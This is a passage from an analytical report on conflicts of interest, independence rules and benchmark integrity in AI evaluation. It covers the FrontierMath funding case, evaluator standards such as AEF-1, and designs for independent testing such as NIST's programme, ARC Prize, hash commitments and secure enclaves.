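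Payment by developers is more worrying in AI than payment by issuers was at S&P, because AI evaluators have so few buyers. S&P rated bonds for many companies and raised its ratings only where it had more at stake. An evaluator with four or five developers as clients has a lot at stake with each. An AI company can also replace an outside evaluator with its own staff more easily than a bond issuer can do without a rating.

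A shift as small as S&P's would be hard to detect in AI scores. Suppose an evaluator raises a developer's scores by two points after the developer starts paying it. A researcher could look for this as Jiang and colleagues did, by comparing the evaluator's scores with a second evaluator's scores for the same models. If the difference between the two evaluators' scores has a standard error of 2.7 points for each model, the researcher would need about 29 of the developer's models from before the payments and 29 from after them to have an 80% chance of finding the effect. Few developers release that many comparable models while a benchmark is in use.

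## Disclosure and independence rules for AI evaluators

A bias of one or two points is hard to detect from scores alone, so evaluators have written rules about the conflicts of interest that could cause it. The rules cover who pays an evaluator, who else employs its staff and who can edit its report. They barely cover who owns the test or who has seen the answers, the two issues that made OpenAI's FrontierMath score so hard to judge.

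### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the standard and quotes its main wording on independence. Section 2.2 covers control by the developer of the model under test, which it calls the system provider: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires it to clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

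A checklist breaks section 2.4 into questions. One is whether anybody working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Others concern shares, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator and the direct holdings of a staff member's spouse, partner or dependants. An evaluator with such a tie must disclose it to readers but can still carry out the evaluation. Of the three sections, only 2.2 rules out a relationship altogether.

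Evaluators helped write these rules, which apply to their own work. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, mentions in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to the standard. Many professions began by writing their own rules, and few other people know the work well enough to write them. But evaluators also have an incentive to write rules they can already meet.

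### How Transluce applies the standard

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and makes software for analysing them, wrote its conflict policy to be consistent with section 2.3. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, gives unusually specific funding figures. In 2025, 6% of Transluce's revenue came from employees of OpenAI and 32% from employees of Anthropic, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. No AI developer gave Transluce money as a company.

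The policy allows Transluce to take developers' money, including fees for evaluations, as long as the funder gets no editorial control and can't forbid any line of research. By November 2026, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. If it does any, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too, for example when showing the result to a regulator. The developer's disclosure is important because many people will see the result only in the developer's documents.

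If Transluce evaluates one of Anthropic's Claude models, anyone who works for Anthropic or has a significant financial interest in it must stay out of the evaluation, and so must anyone whose spouse, partner or dependant has such an interest. Other staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may then exclude them or check their work more closely. When Transluce publishes the results, it must disclose whether it has received money from Anthropic, Anthropic's immediate competitors or the employees of either.

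The policy doesn't specify how large a financial interest must be to count as significant. It defines "direct equity" but never uses the term in its rules. The automatic exclusion applies only to the developer in which a person has the interest, so someone with a large holding of OpenAI shares could evaluate Claude unless Transluce decided otherwise. The 6% and 32% include only donors who were employed by a developer when they gave. Donations from a founder who had left a month earlier, or from an investor who never worked there, would be part of the other 62%.

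Donations on this scale can make an evaluator dependent on its donors even if none of them asks for anything. If Anthropic lost much of its value, its employees would presumably have less to give, so Transluce has a financial reason to hope that Anthropic does well. That doesn't show that its evaluations are lenient, and people who give to an evaluator may well want it to be strict. It would help to know how many donors there were, because an evaluator that gets 32% of its revenue from one person risks more by upsetting a donor than one that gets it from fifty.

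### METR's general test and the journals' fixed rules

METR also relies on donations, and developers give it free access to their models. It commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes a general test from METR's policy, in which staff write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

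Scientific journals and medical societies rely more on fixed definitions. Bak-Coleman cites the journal PNAS, which treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, in their rules for the panels that write their treatment guidelines, count members' ties to any company whose product competes with one that the guideline discusses. A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

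METR's test can cover almost anything, including a brother's shares or an old friendship. But METR has to guess what a stranger would think of it, and people tend to trust their own motives. The 48-month rule doesn't cover a job that ended five years ago, but anyone with an author's CV can check whether they followed it. An evaluator could use both, with automatic disclosure for a list of common ties and the general test for everything else.

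Journals can also enforce their rules, because an editor can refuse a paper without a declaration. But developers announce most of their scores on their own websites, where no outside editor can block publication.

An evaluator's contract can matter as much as its policy. In October 2026, Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would lead to meaningful oversight. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided a test case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

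Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can't check those conclusions properly, but they know that and can allow for it. Epoch AI had much weaker terms in November 2024, when it needed OpenAI's permission even to name the company as a funder.

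### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman published two criticisms of the AI Evaluator Forum within a week. In the first, on 28 November 2026, he argues that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and finance the charities that support evaluators, while staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about a supposedly independent environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

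The field is small. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, a company behind a certification for AI agents. Such connections expose evaluators to the industry's influence, though they aren't evidence that any evaluation was wrong, and it would be hard to staff an evaluator entirely with people who had never worked in AI. But METR's own test is about what a reasonable outsider would think, and some reasonable outsiders would trust its work less if they knew about all these connections.

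People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and on 3 December published a second criticism, which lists what he calls loopholes. The Forum does not appear to have answered the second criticism publicly.

As Bak-Coleman argues, the question about employment is too narrow because it covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives a real example of each. A METR report that evaluated OpenAI credits someone who had recently worked at OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that job. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to the GPT-4o safety report later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. One of METR's evaluators was discussing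 a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

The standard's text covers more than its checklist. Section 2.4 requires disclosure of any relevant potential conflict, which obviously includes a possible job with the company under assessment. METR seems to have read it that way, because it disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But an evaluator in a hurry will answer no to every question on the checklist and assume it has finished. Adding questions about the past four years and about job talks would solve most of the problem.

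Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 forbids only the developer of the model under test from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that rule, though the checklist would reveal any shares it held in the evaluator. His example is Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an assessor of OpenAI's systems in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor that competes with the developer being assessed would gain from an assessment that was too harsh, so a reader who looks only for leniency would miss the bias.

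The checklist's specific question about family ties covers only spouses, partners and dependants. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a man who evaluates a company in which his sister owns shares, a conflict that no item on the checklist covers. As with the job talks, the general rule in section 2.4 would cover this if the evaluator thought to apply it.

He also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The questions he quotes cover staff, their families and competitors with shares in the evaluator, but not donors. The percentages Transluce voluntarily discloses are an improvement, but they leave out donors who are only investors.

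His objection about future access is harder to answer by rewriting the standard. An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation may soften a report in order to be invited back. It could disclose that it depends on the developer, but so could every other evaluator that a developer can turn away, and readers wouldn't learn which of them had softened their reports. Benchmark testers depend less on developers because anyone can buy access to most released models, although some hosting companies' terms prohibit benchmarking. They still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

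Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest, and that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and about a third are self-citations. The gaps he found in AEF-1 support his complaint, because other fields had already written rules on recent jobs and ties to competitors.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum had itself gone further in September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with access to the systems, data and people that its own senior risk assessors can use. The letter sets five conditions:

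1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can report their methods, findings and terms of access, and the company can remove material only for a limited time and for specified reasons such as security or privacy.
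4. The company can't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the evaluator's funding is secure even if it publishes them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter's independence condition is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1. No leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, including competitors of the company being evaluated. The evaluator should also have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Scale AI would fail the condition on two counts, because Meta owns nearly half of it and it sells training data to developers.

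An evaluator can still charge for the evaluation itself. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in larger, established industries. The letter is compatible with this if the fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. But it doesn't guarantee that a critical evaluator will be invited back, so it only partly addresses Bak-Coleman's worry about future access.

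The conditions bind nobody. The signatories were asking companies to accept them, and two of the companies' most important recent commitments came from elsewhere.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six companies made the first of these commitments on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of safety checks. A company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

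Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind, and she would probably gain from a rule requiring assessors to be accredited. Her complaint is still fair, and anyone can check it against the accord, which is two pages long.

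One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. The companies' second commitment, a set of deadlines, makes this more likely. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for its controls in place. An auditor who arrives before the standards exist may well help write them. The companies haven't agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

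These terms let each company choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Under the accord, a board committee receives the auditor's findings, which is a useful addition if its members are really independent.

### The EU's plan to score evaluators

The European Union is working on the definition that the accord lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice explains the role external evaluators should play. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should be free from managerial, financial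 and operational influence by the company whose model it assesses.

A score suits independence better than a yes or no, because an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer is in a different position from one that gets 60%. A regulator would also judge the evaluators, whereas under AEF-1 they fill in their own checklists. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, which are probably the hardest to write. The AI Office published its response in October and may still change its position.

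At least as the Commission summarizes it, the proposal covers only the influence of the company under assessment, not that of its competitors. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 has the same gap.

### Why these rules would have missed much of the FrontierMath problem

OpenAI ran o3 on FrontierMath itself, so no rule for outside evaluators would have applied to its score of 25.2%.

AEF-1 would have covered Epoch AI's own tests of OpenAI's models if the standard had existed and Epoch AI had adopted it. Epoch AI was free to publish any score, and there is no sign that OpenAI controlled it, so it would have met section 2.2. Section 2.4 would have required Epoch AI to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, so Epoch AI couldn't have accepted a contract that kept the payment secret. Readers would have learned about the payment in November 2024, but perhaps not that OpenAI owned the problems and had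 most of the answers.

The rules work even less well when Epoch AI tests a Google model on FrontierMath. Google is then the system provider and doesn't control Epoch AI. If no one on the team works for Google or a competitor, and no competitor has shares in Epoch AI, the evaluator can truthfully answer no to the questions about jobs and shares, even though OpenAI, a competitor of Google, owns the test.

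Transluce's policy covers funding, staff and editorial control, and likewise omits ownership of test material. The accord and the EU's proposal are about safety, so they hardly cover mathematics benchmarks. This focus is understandable, because safety evaluators usually worry about getting enough access to the developer's model, whereas the worry with a private benchmark is that the developer has too much access to the test.

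### What a benchmark should disclose

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an AI evaluation. The template covers six features, along with the evaluators' justifications, limitations and assumptions. A benchmark needs a similar document about the test itself. The left column of the table lists twelve suggested items for that document, and the right column applies them to FrontierMath at its launch in November 2024, using information that became public later.

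| Item to disclose | FrontierMath in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who paid for the problems, and how much | OpenAI; the sum is still not public |
| Who owns them | OpenAI |
| Who has the problem statements | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Who has the answers | Epoch AI and, for a large part of the problems, OpenAI, which was due to receive all but 50 solutions |
| What each holder may do with them | OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them; no known limit on using them to choose between versions of a model |
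| Who can run the test, and how often each has done so | OpenAI at will, others through Epoch AI; OpenAI's number of runs is unknown |
| Who can block the publication of a score | Nobody could block Epoch AI's results; OpenAI decided whether to publish its own |
| Who can block an outside check of the answers | OpenAI, whose written consent Epoch AI needed to share them |
| What the contract keeps secret | The source of the funding and OpenAI's access to much of the data |
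| What the problems' authors knew | Many didn't know that OpenAI was involved |
| How difficult the problems are | About a quarter were at the level of student competitions or undergraduate courses |
| How many answers are wrong, and who rules on corrections | Unknown at the time; Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems |

Epoch AI's December footnote would have covered only half of the first item. Mathematicians deciding whether to contribute would have cared most about who was paying and who would own their work. The items on answers, permitted uses and number of runs matter more to readers of the o3 score. For example, if OpenAI had disclosed that it ran the test twice, readers could have ruled out a large gain from picking the best of many versions.

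Epoch AI's contract kept it from disclosing some of the most important items. According to Tamay Besiroglu, the contract barred Epoch AI from revealing who had funded the work and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch AI says it could still have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, which would have been enough for some of them to decline the work. Readers of the o3 score could have learned who held the answers only if OpenAI had told them or a different contract had allowed Epoch AI to do so.

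The builder should complete the list before the first author agrees to write a problem, and update it whenever someone new receives a copy. It should write "none" or "unknown" where that applies, because readers can't interpret a blank. A developer that publishes its own score should also report how often it ran the test and whether it used the results during development. It should put this next to the score, since few people will look up a separate page.

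Even with a complete list of disclosures, readers wouldn't know how many points to subtract, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that they may subtract too few. Some disclosures, such as a promise not to train on the problems, also depend on trust, although an auditor could confirm who owns the problems by reading the contract.

A benchmark builder has to get the right to publish these facts before it signs a contract. When Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI, the contract it had signed already let OpenAI decide.

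## Ways to hold, fund and run a test independently

Epoch AI accepted its contract because a developer was paying for the benchmark and would own it. Other organisations have found different ways to pay for a test, store its answers and run it, though several are only prototypes or proposals.

### A government host for other people's data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, launched a testing programme in July 2026. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task for AI to perform, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data, runs the tests and publishes the scores with margins of uncertainty. The programme runs on public money and donated data, so no developer has to pay for a test. In return for their data, providers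 learn how well leading models perform a task they care about.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests. In each one, the model receives text and an image and replies in text.

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

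The larger tests can reveal much smaller differences than FrontierMath. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 independent trials and 1.8 points on 290.

NIST has hardly tried the system yet. At launch it had results for one model, apparently an open-source one from autumn 2025 that it calls "Example Model 1", and it doesn't seem to have published a commercial model's score since. It will accept very few additional tests and models in the first of four phases. It eventually wants hundreds of tests but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST warns on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page not to expect similar performance on other tasks. None of the first three tests covers the mathematics, programming or office work that developers usually advertise.

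Companies may also hesitate to trust NIST with their most valuable models. The agency promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. It is unclear from the road map whether a company could supply a dataset and also enter a model. If it could, it would know the answers to the test its model was taking, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

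A government agency is also open to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld key documents about a separate, voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. NIST's programme is more open, since it publishes its evaluation plans and the results of every submitted system, and names the organisation behind each one. Data providers could also run an open-source model on their own data and compare the score with NIST's.

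### ARC Prize takes developers' money but keeps the tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that require a model to work out unfamiliar rules. Developers help pay for it. The foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* names five AI companies as sponsors of the third edition, ARC-AGI-3. Their donations pay for more and better puzzles, the software that runs them, and work to get researchers to use them.

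Unlike OpenAI with FrontierMath, the ARC Prize Foundation's sponsors don't receive the hidden tasks. Under the foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, they also have no say over which models it tests or when it publishes the results. The foundation discloses all its donors. Staff and board members must disclose past jobs at a developer and pending ones, which the AEF-1 checklist doesn't cover. They must also stay out of decisions about that developer's results. A panel of three professors reviews the policy and methods, but not each result.

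The foundation divides its tasks into three groups:

- Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them.
- The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the developers' servers.
- It reserves the private tasks for a competition. Entrants submit programs, which run without internet access.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for the second edition. The competition is the safer of the two tests, but a company that won't hand over its model can't enter it.

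Hidden tasks can expose a system that has adapted too closely to the public ones. In 2024, ARC Prize Foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the program that won a 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. A newer program by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%, respectively. The public tasks were somewhat easier, so overfitting may explain only part of the older program's drop.

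The semi-private tasks can leak when the foundation tests a model. It requires developers to agree not to retain test data, but it can't inspect their servers and admits that some tasks may leak over time. In June 2026, it declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. This kept the tasks safer but left readers without a verified score.

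To limit the damage from leaks, the foundation releases a new edition roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when a model nears 100% on both sets of tasks, so this warning becomes less useful as models improve.

Another of its checks may be too strict. When an outsider submits a program for verification on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. A score near 50% on 120 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a legitimate program would fail this check about half the time by chance. The foundation tried to make the two sets of tasks equally difficult, which reduces the effect of chance but can't remove it.

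Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model set a record on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that the company used the actual tasks. On Witness, another private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

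Developers also argue over the test conditions. OpenAI objected that, with newer software and two additional settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepts settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation may now publish separate scores for a minimal standard interface and for one that uses the developer's own tools. Readers can then see how much of a lead comes from the software. However, the foundation runs each test only once, and its $10,000 limit per run could exclude the most expensive settings.

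### A consortium that tests its own members

MLCommons is an industry consortium whose members include Google and other AI developers. It owns AILuminate, a safety benchmark of how AI systems respond to hazardous requests, and runs the official test itself. A consortium could hold a capability benchmark in the same way.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. A group of AI models grades the answers. MLCommons published reports on 13 systems under version 1.0.

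With this many prompts, MLCommons could easily detect that a developer had tuned its model to the practice set. If a model gave acceptable answers to half of the prompts, the difference between its practice and official scores would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. MLCommons would therefore usually detect a two-point advantage on the practice set, whereas a comparison using 50 held-out FrontierMath problems could reliably detect only an advantage of about 19 points. Many of the prompts are probably similar, which would make the MLCommons comparison less precise. The comparison would also miss training that improved a model's answers to both sets equally.

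The members pay for the organisation and help to set its standards, so they might capture it. Google's rivals in the consortium have good reason to object to a test that suits Gemini. They have less reason to object to a test that is too easy for everyone, because they would all get good grades. Competition between members is therefore more likely to keep the ranking fair than to keep the test hard enough. Giving outside experts votes on the test's difficulty and grade boundaries would help, especially if none of them worked for a member.

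MLCommons also limits what companies can claim in their advertising. Under its rules, a company that states its grade must include the language, the version, the system tested and the date it looked up the result. This makes it harder to pass off an old grade as a new one.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, would let private firms do the testing but stop developers from choosing the firm. Its proposed federally overseen clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal covers safety audits, but the same body could assign an auditor to run a capability benchmark.

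Random assignment and a central fund were also part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, but the federation's four main recommendations don't include that reform's unannounced repeat checks. Nobody has built the clearinghouse.

Pooling developers' fees means an auditor loses less money by displeasing a client. Suppose five developers each pay $2 million a year into a fund that ten auditors share equally. If one developer leaves over a bad result, each auditor loses $200,000. If that developer had hired one auditor directly for the same $2 million, that auditor would have lost all of it. The ten auditors together still lose $2 million, so they all have some reason to keep the developers happy. A compulsory fee would remove this pressure, but it would probably need an act of Congress.

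A clearinghouse can also come under political pressure, since whoever controls accreditation can exclude an auditor whose findings are unwelcome. In response, the federation wants Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors instead of relying on them to do all the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits.

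Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, without government involvement. The non-profit would take advice from industry and civil society and decide who qualifies as an assessor. This arrangement would also reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool their money. The AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a partial precedent. But a private fund can't compel anyone to pay, and its largest contributors could threaten to leave.

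### Committing to the answers in advance

A digital fingerprint of the answer key, or cryptographic hash, guards against later changes. If the custodian publishes one hash per problem instead of one for the whole key, an auditor can check a sample without seeing the rest:

1. For each problem, the custodian creates a file with the question, the answer and a long random string.
2. It puts each file through a hash function, a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Finding another file with the same code is practically impossible.
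3. It publishes the codes on a dated page before it tests any model.
4. After the tests, a public lottery picks some of the problems, and the custodian shows the auditor those files.
5. The auditor recalculates the codes and checks that the custodian marked the models' logged answers against the same files.

Without the random string, a funder that had the exact text of the bead problem could add a possible answer, calculate the code and see whether it matched the published one. It could check as many guesses as it liked this way.

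If the custodian had secretly used different answers for 30 of 300 problems, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those 30 about 89% of the time. Publishing the 20 sampled problems would mean replacing them, which could cost up to $150,000 at $7,500 each. The custodian could avoid this by showing them only to the auditor.

The method is cheap, but it solves a narrow problem. If the codes predate a model, they show that nobody picked the problems after seeing what that model could do. Someone else could still have a copy of the answers, so the codes would not have prevented or revealed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

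### PeerBench and the retirement of problems

PeerBench, a prototype by Wohnig and colleagues, combines such commitments with many independent test authors. Each author owns a small private test, runs the models on it and calculates their scores. A central server records a commitment to each test and its scoring program, and publishes the rankings. In the full design, authors and reviewers would put down deposits, which they would lose for misconduct. Lost deposits, and possibly fees from developers, would be used to pay honest participants.

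At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. If q is the average rating and ρ is the author's reputation score, the test's weight in a model's total is 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100), or zero if that is negative. A test with an average rating of 1.5 by an author with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. If every reviewer rates a test −1, its weight is zero regardless of the author's reputation, because the ratings contribute −0.7 and reputation can add at most 0.6.

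No single funder could easily control such a benchmark, but its reviewers have an incentive to copy earlier reviews. They can see each other's ratings of a test, and their reputation depends on how closely they agree with the consensus. Hiding the ratings until everyone has submitted one would reduce this incentive.

An author could also secretly give a developer the questions. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch this by comparing a model's scores across authors, since a much higher score on one author's tests would look suspicious. That would work for large advantages, but small ones would be hard to distinguish from random variation, especially if each author contributes only a few problems.

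PeerBench limits leaks through model access by retiring an old test whenever a new one arrives. The server publishes the retired test with the models' answers so outsiders can look for errors. A retired test never counts towards a later model's score. But a developer could have trained its next model on tests that its previous model took and that are still in use. The new model's first score is therefore preliminary until the server has retired all those tests.

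It would be fairer to test every model at the same time on new problems and then discard the problems. But developers would have to wait for the next test date, and authors would have to write a new test each time. The prototype prioritizes immediate scores and leaves simultaneous tests for later.

Replacing problems is expensive even at a moderate rate. A benchmark of 300 problems that replaced a fifth of them every three months would need 240 new problems a year, which would cost $1.8 million at $7,500 each. The new problems may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the custodian would have to pay to run some older models on both to tell progress from a change in difficulty. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that NIST or MLCommons could host the tests, with modest submission fees and public money covering the costs. Researchers who need open problems for their daily work could use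 the retired ones.

### Running the model and the test in a sealed computer

Usually, either the developer has to give the evaluator its model or the evaluator has to send the developer its questions. Existing methods protect developers better than evaluators, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

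The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything in that memory with a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
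2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special rights.
3. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list with a secret key built into the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) calls this remote attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also compares the hashes with those of public source code that it has inspected, so it knows which software is running.
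5. Both sides upload their material through encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only if both have approved it. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only approved operations that can't send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall results to the evaluator and shuts down.

In a 2026 pilot, the partners tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used private AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. A 2024 trial by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so the pilot is the first evidence that organisations will trust the method with confidential material.

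An enclave still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues say its protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, or somebody obtains the chip's secrets. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions ran the computers. The evaluators depended on the chip maker and on their own checks of the software. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company would separate the two roles, if Google were willing to put its model on that company's machines.

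The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, so overhead doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Model size may be one, because the pilot used a single H100 chip and the largest models need many chips working together. For FrontierMath, the enclave would also have to support the Python tools and long reasoning that Epoch AI normally allows.

The enclave also can't verify that the developer uploaded the model it sells. A company could submit a specially tuned version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The evaluator could check by asking both the model in the enclave and the public service some harmless questions and comparing the answers. Small differences would prove little, since a model's answers often vary, but a large difference in accuracy or style would be hard to explain if the models were the same.

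OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the non-profit's early funders. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the test. Google's funding is a conflict of interest, but it is less worrying than it would be for a secret answer key, because outsiders can inspect the software.

### Tests that nobody has the answers to

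The solution to a problem can't leak if nobody knows it. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore uses unsolved questions, and a program checks the solutions. Mathematicians proposed the questions, and an editorial board of three other mathematicians judged whether they were important enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI is the only owner of Open Problems, but not of the original FrontierMath.

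The collection has been in use since July 2026. Epoch AI tests leading models on each problem four times and allows up to a million tokens per attempt. If the program accepts a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the total. Epoch AI then retires the problem, because a later model could copy the solution. It doesn't publish percentage scores because it retires solved problems.

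This design works only for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A program can confirm that a mathematical object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. The collection therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory and leaves out many important questions. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so a model may fail because the task is impossible. Its later benchmark of Erdős problems covers a wider range of mathematics because a computer checks complete proofs, but that method still wouldn't work for most office work or scientific judgement.

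Unsolved problems are also a poor way to rank models. The Erdős results, for example, provide very little information about the four models that solved nothing. The collection would work better alongside an ordinary benchmark than as a replacement for one.

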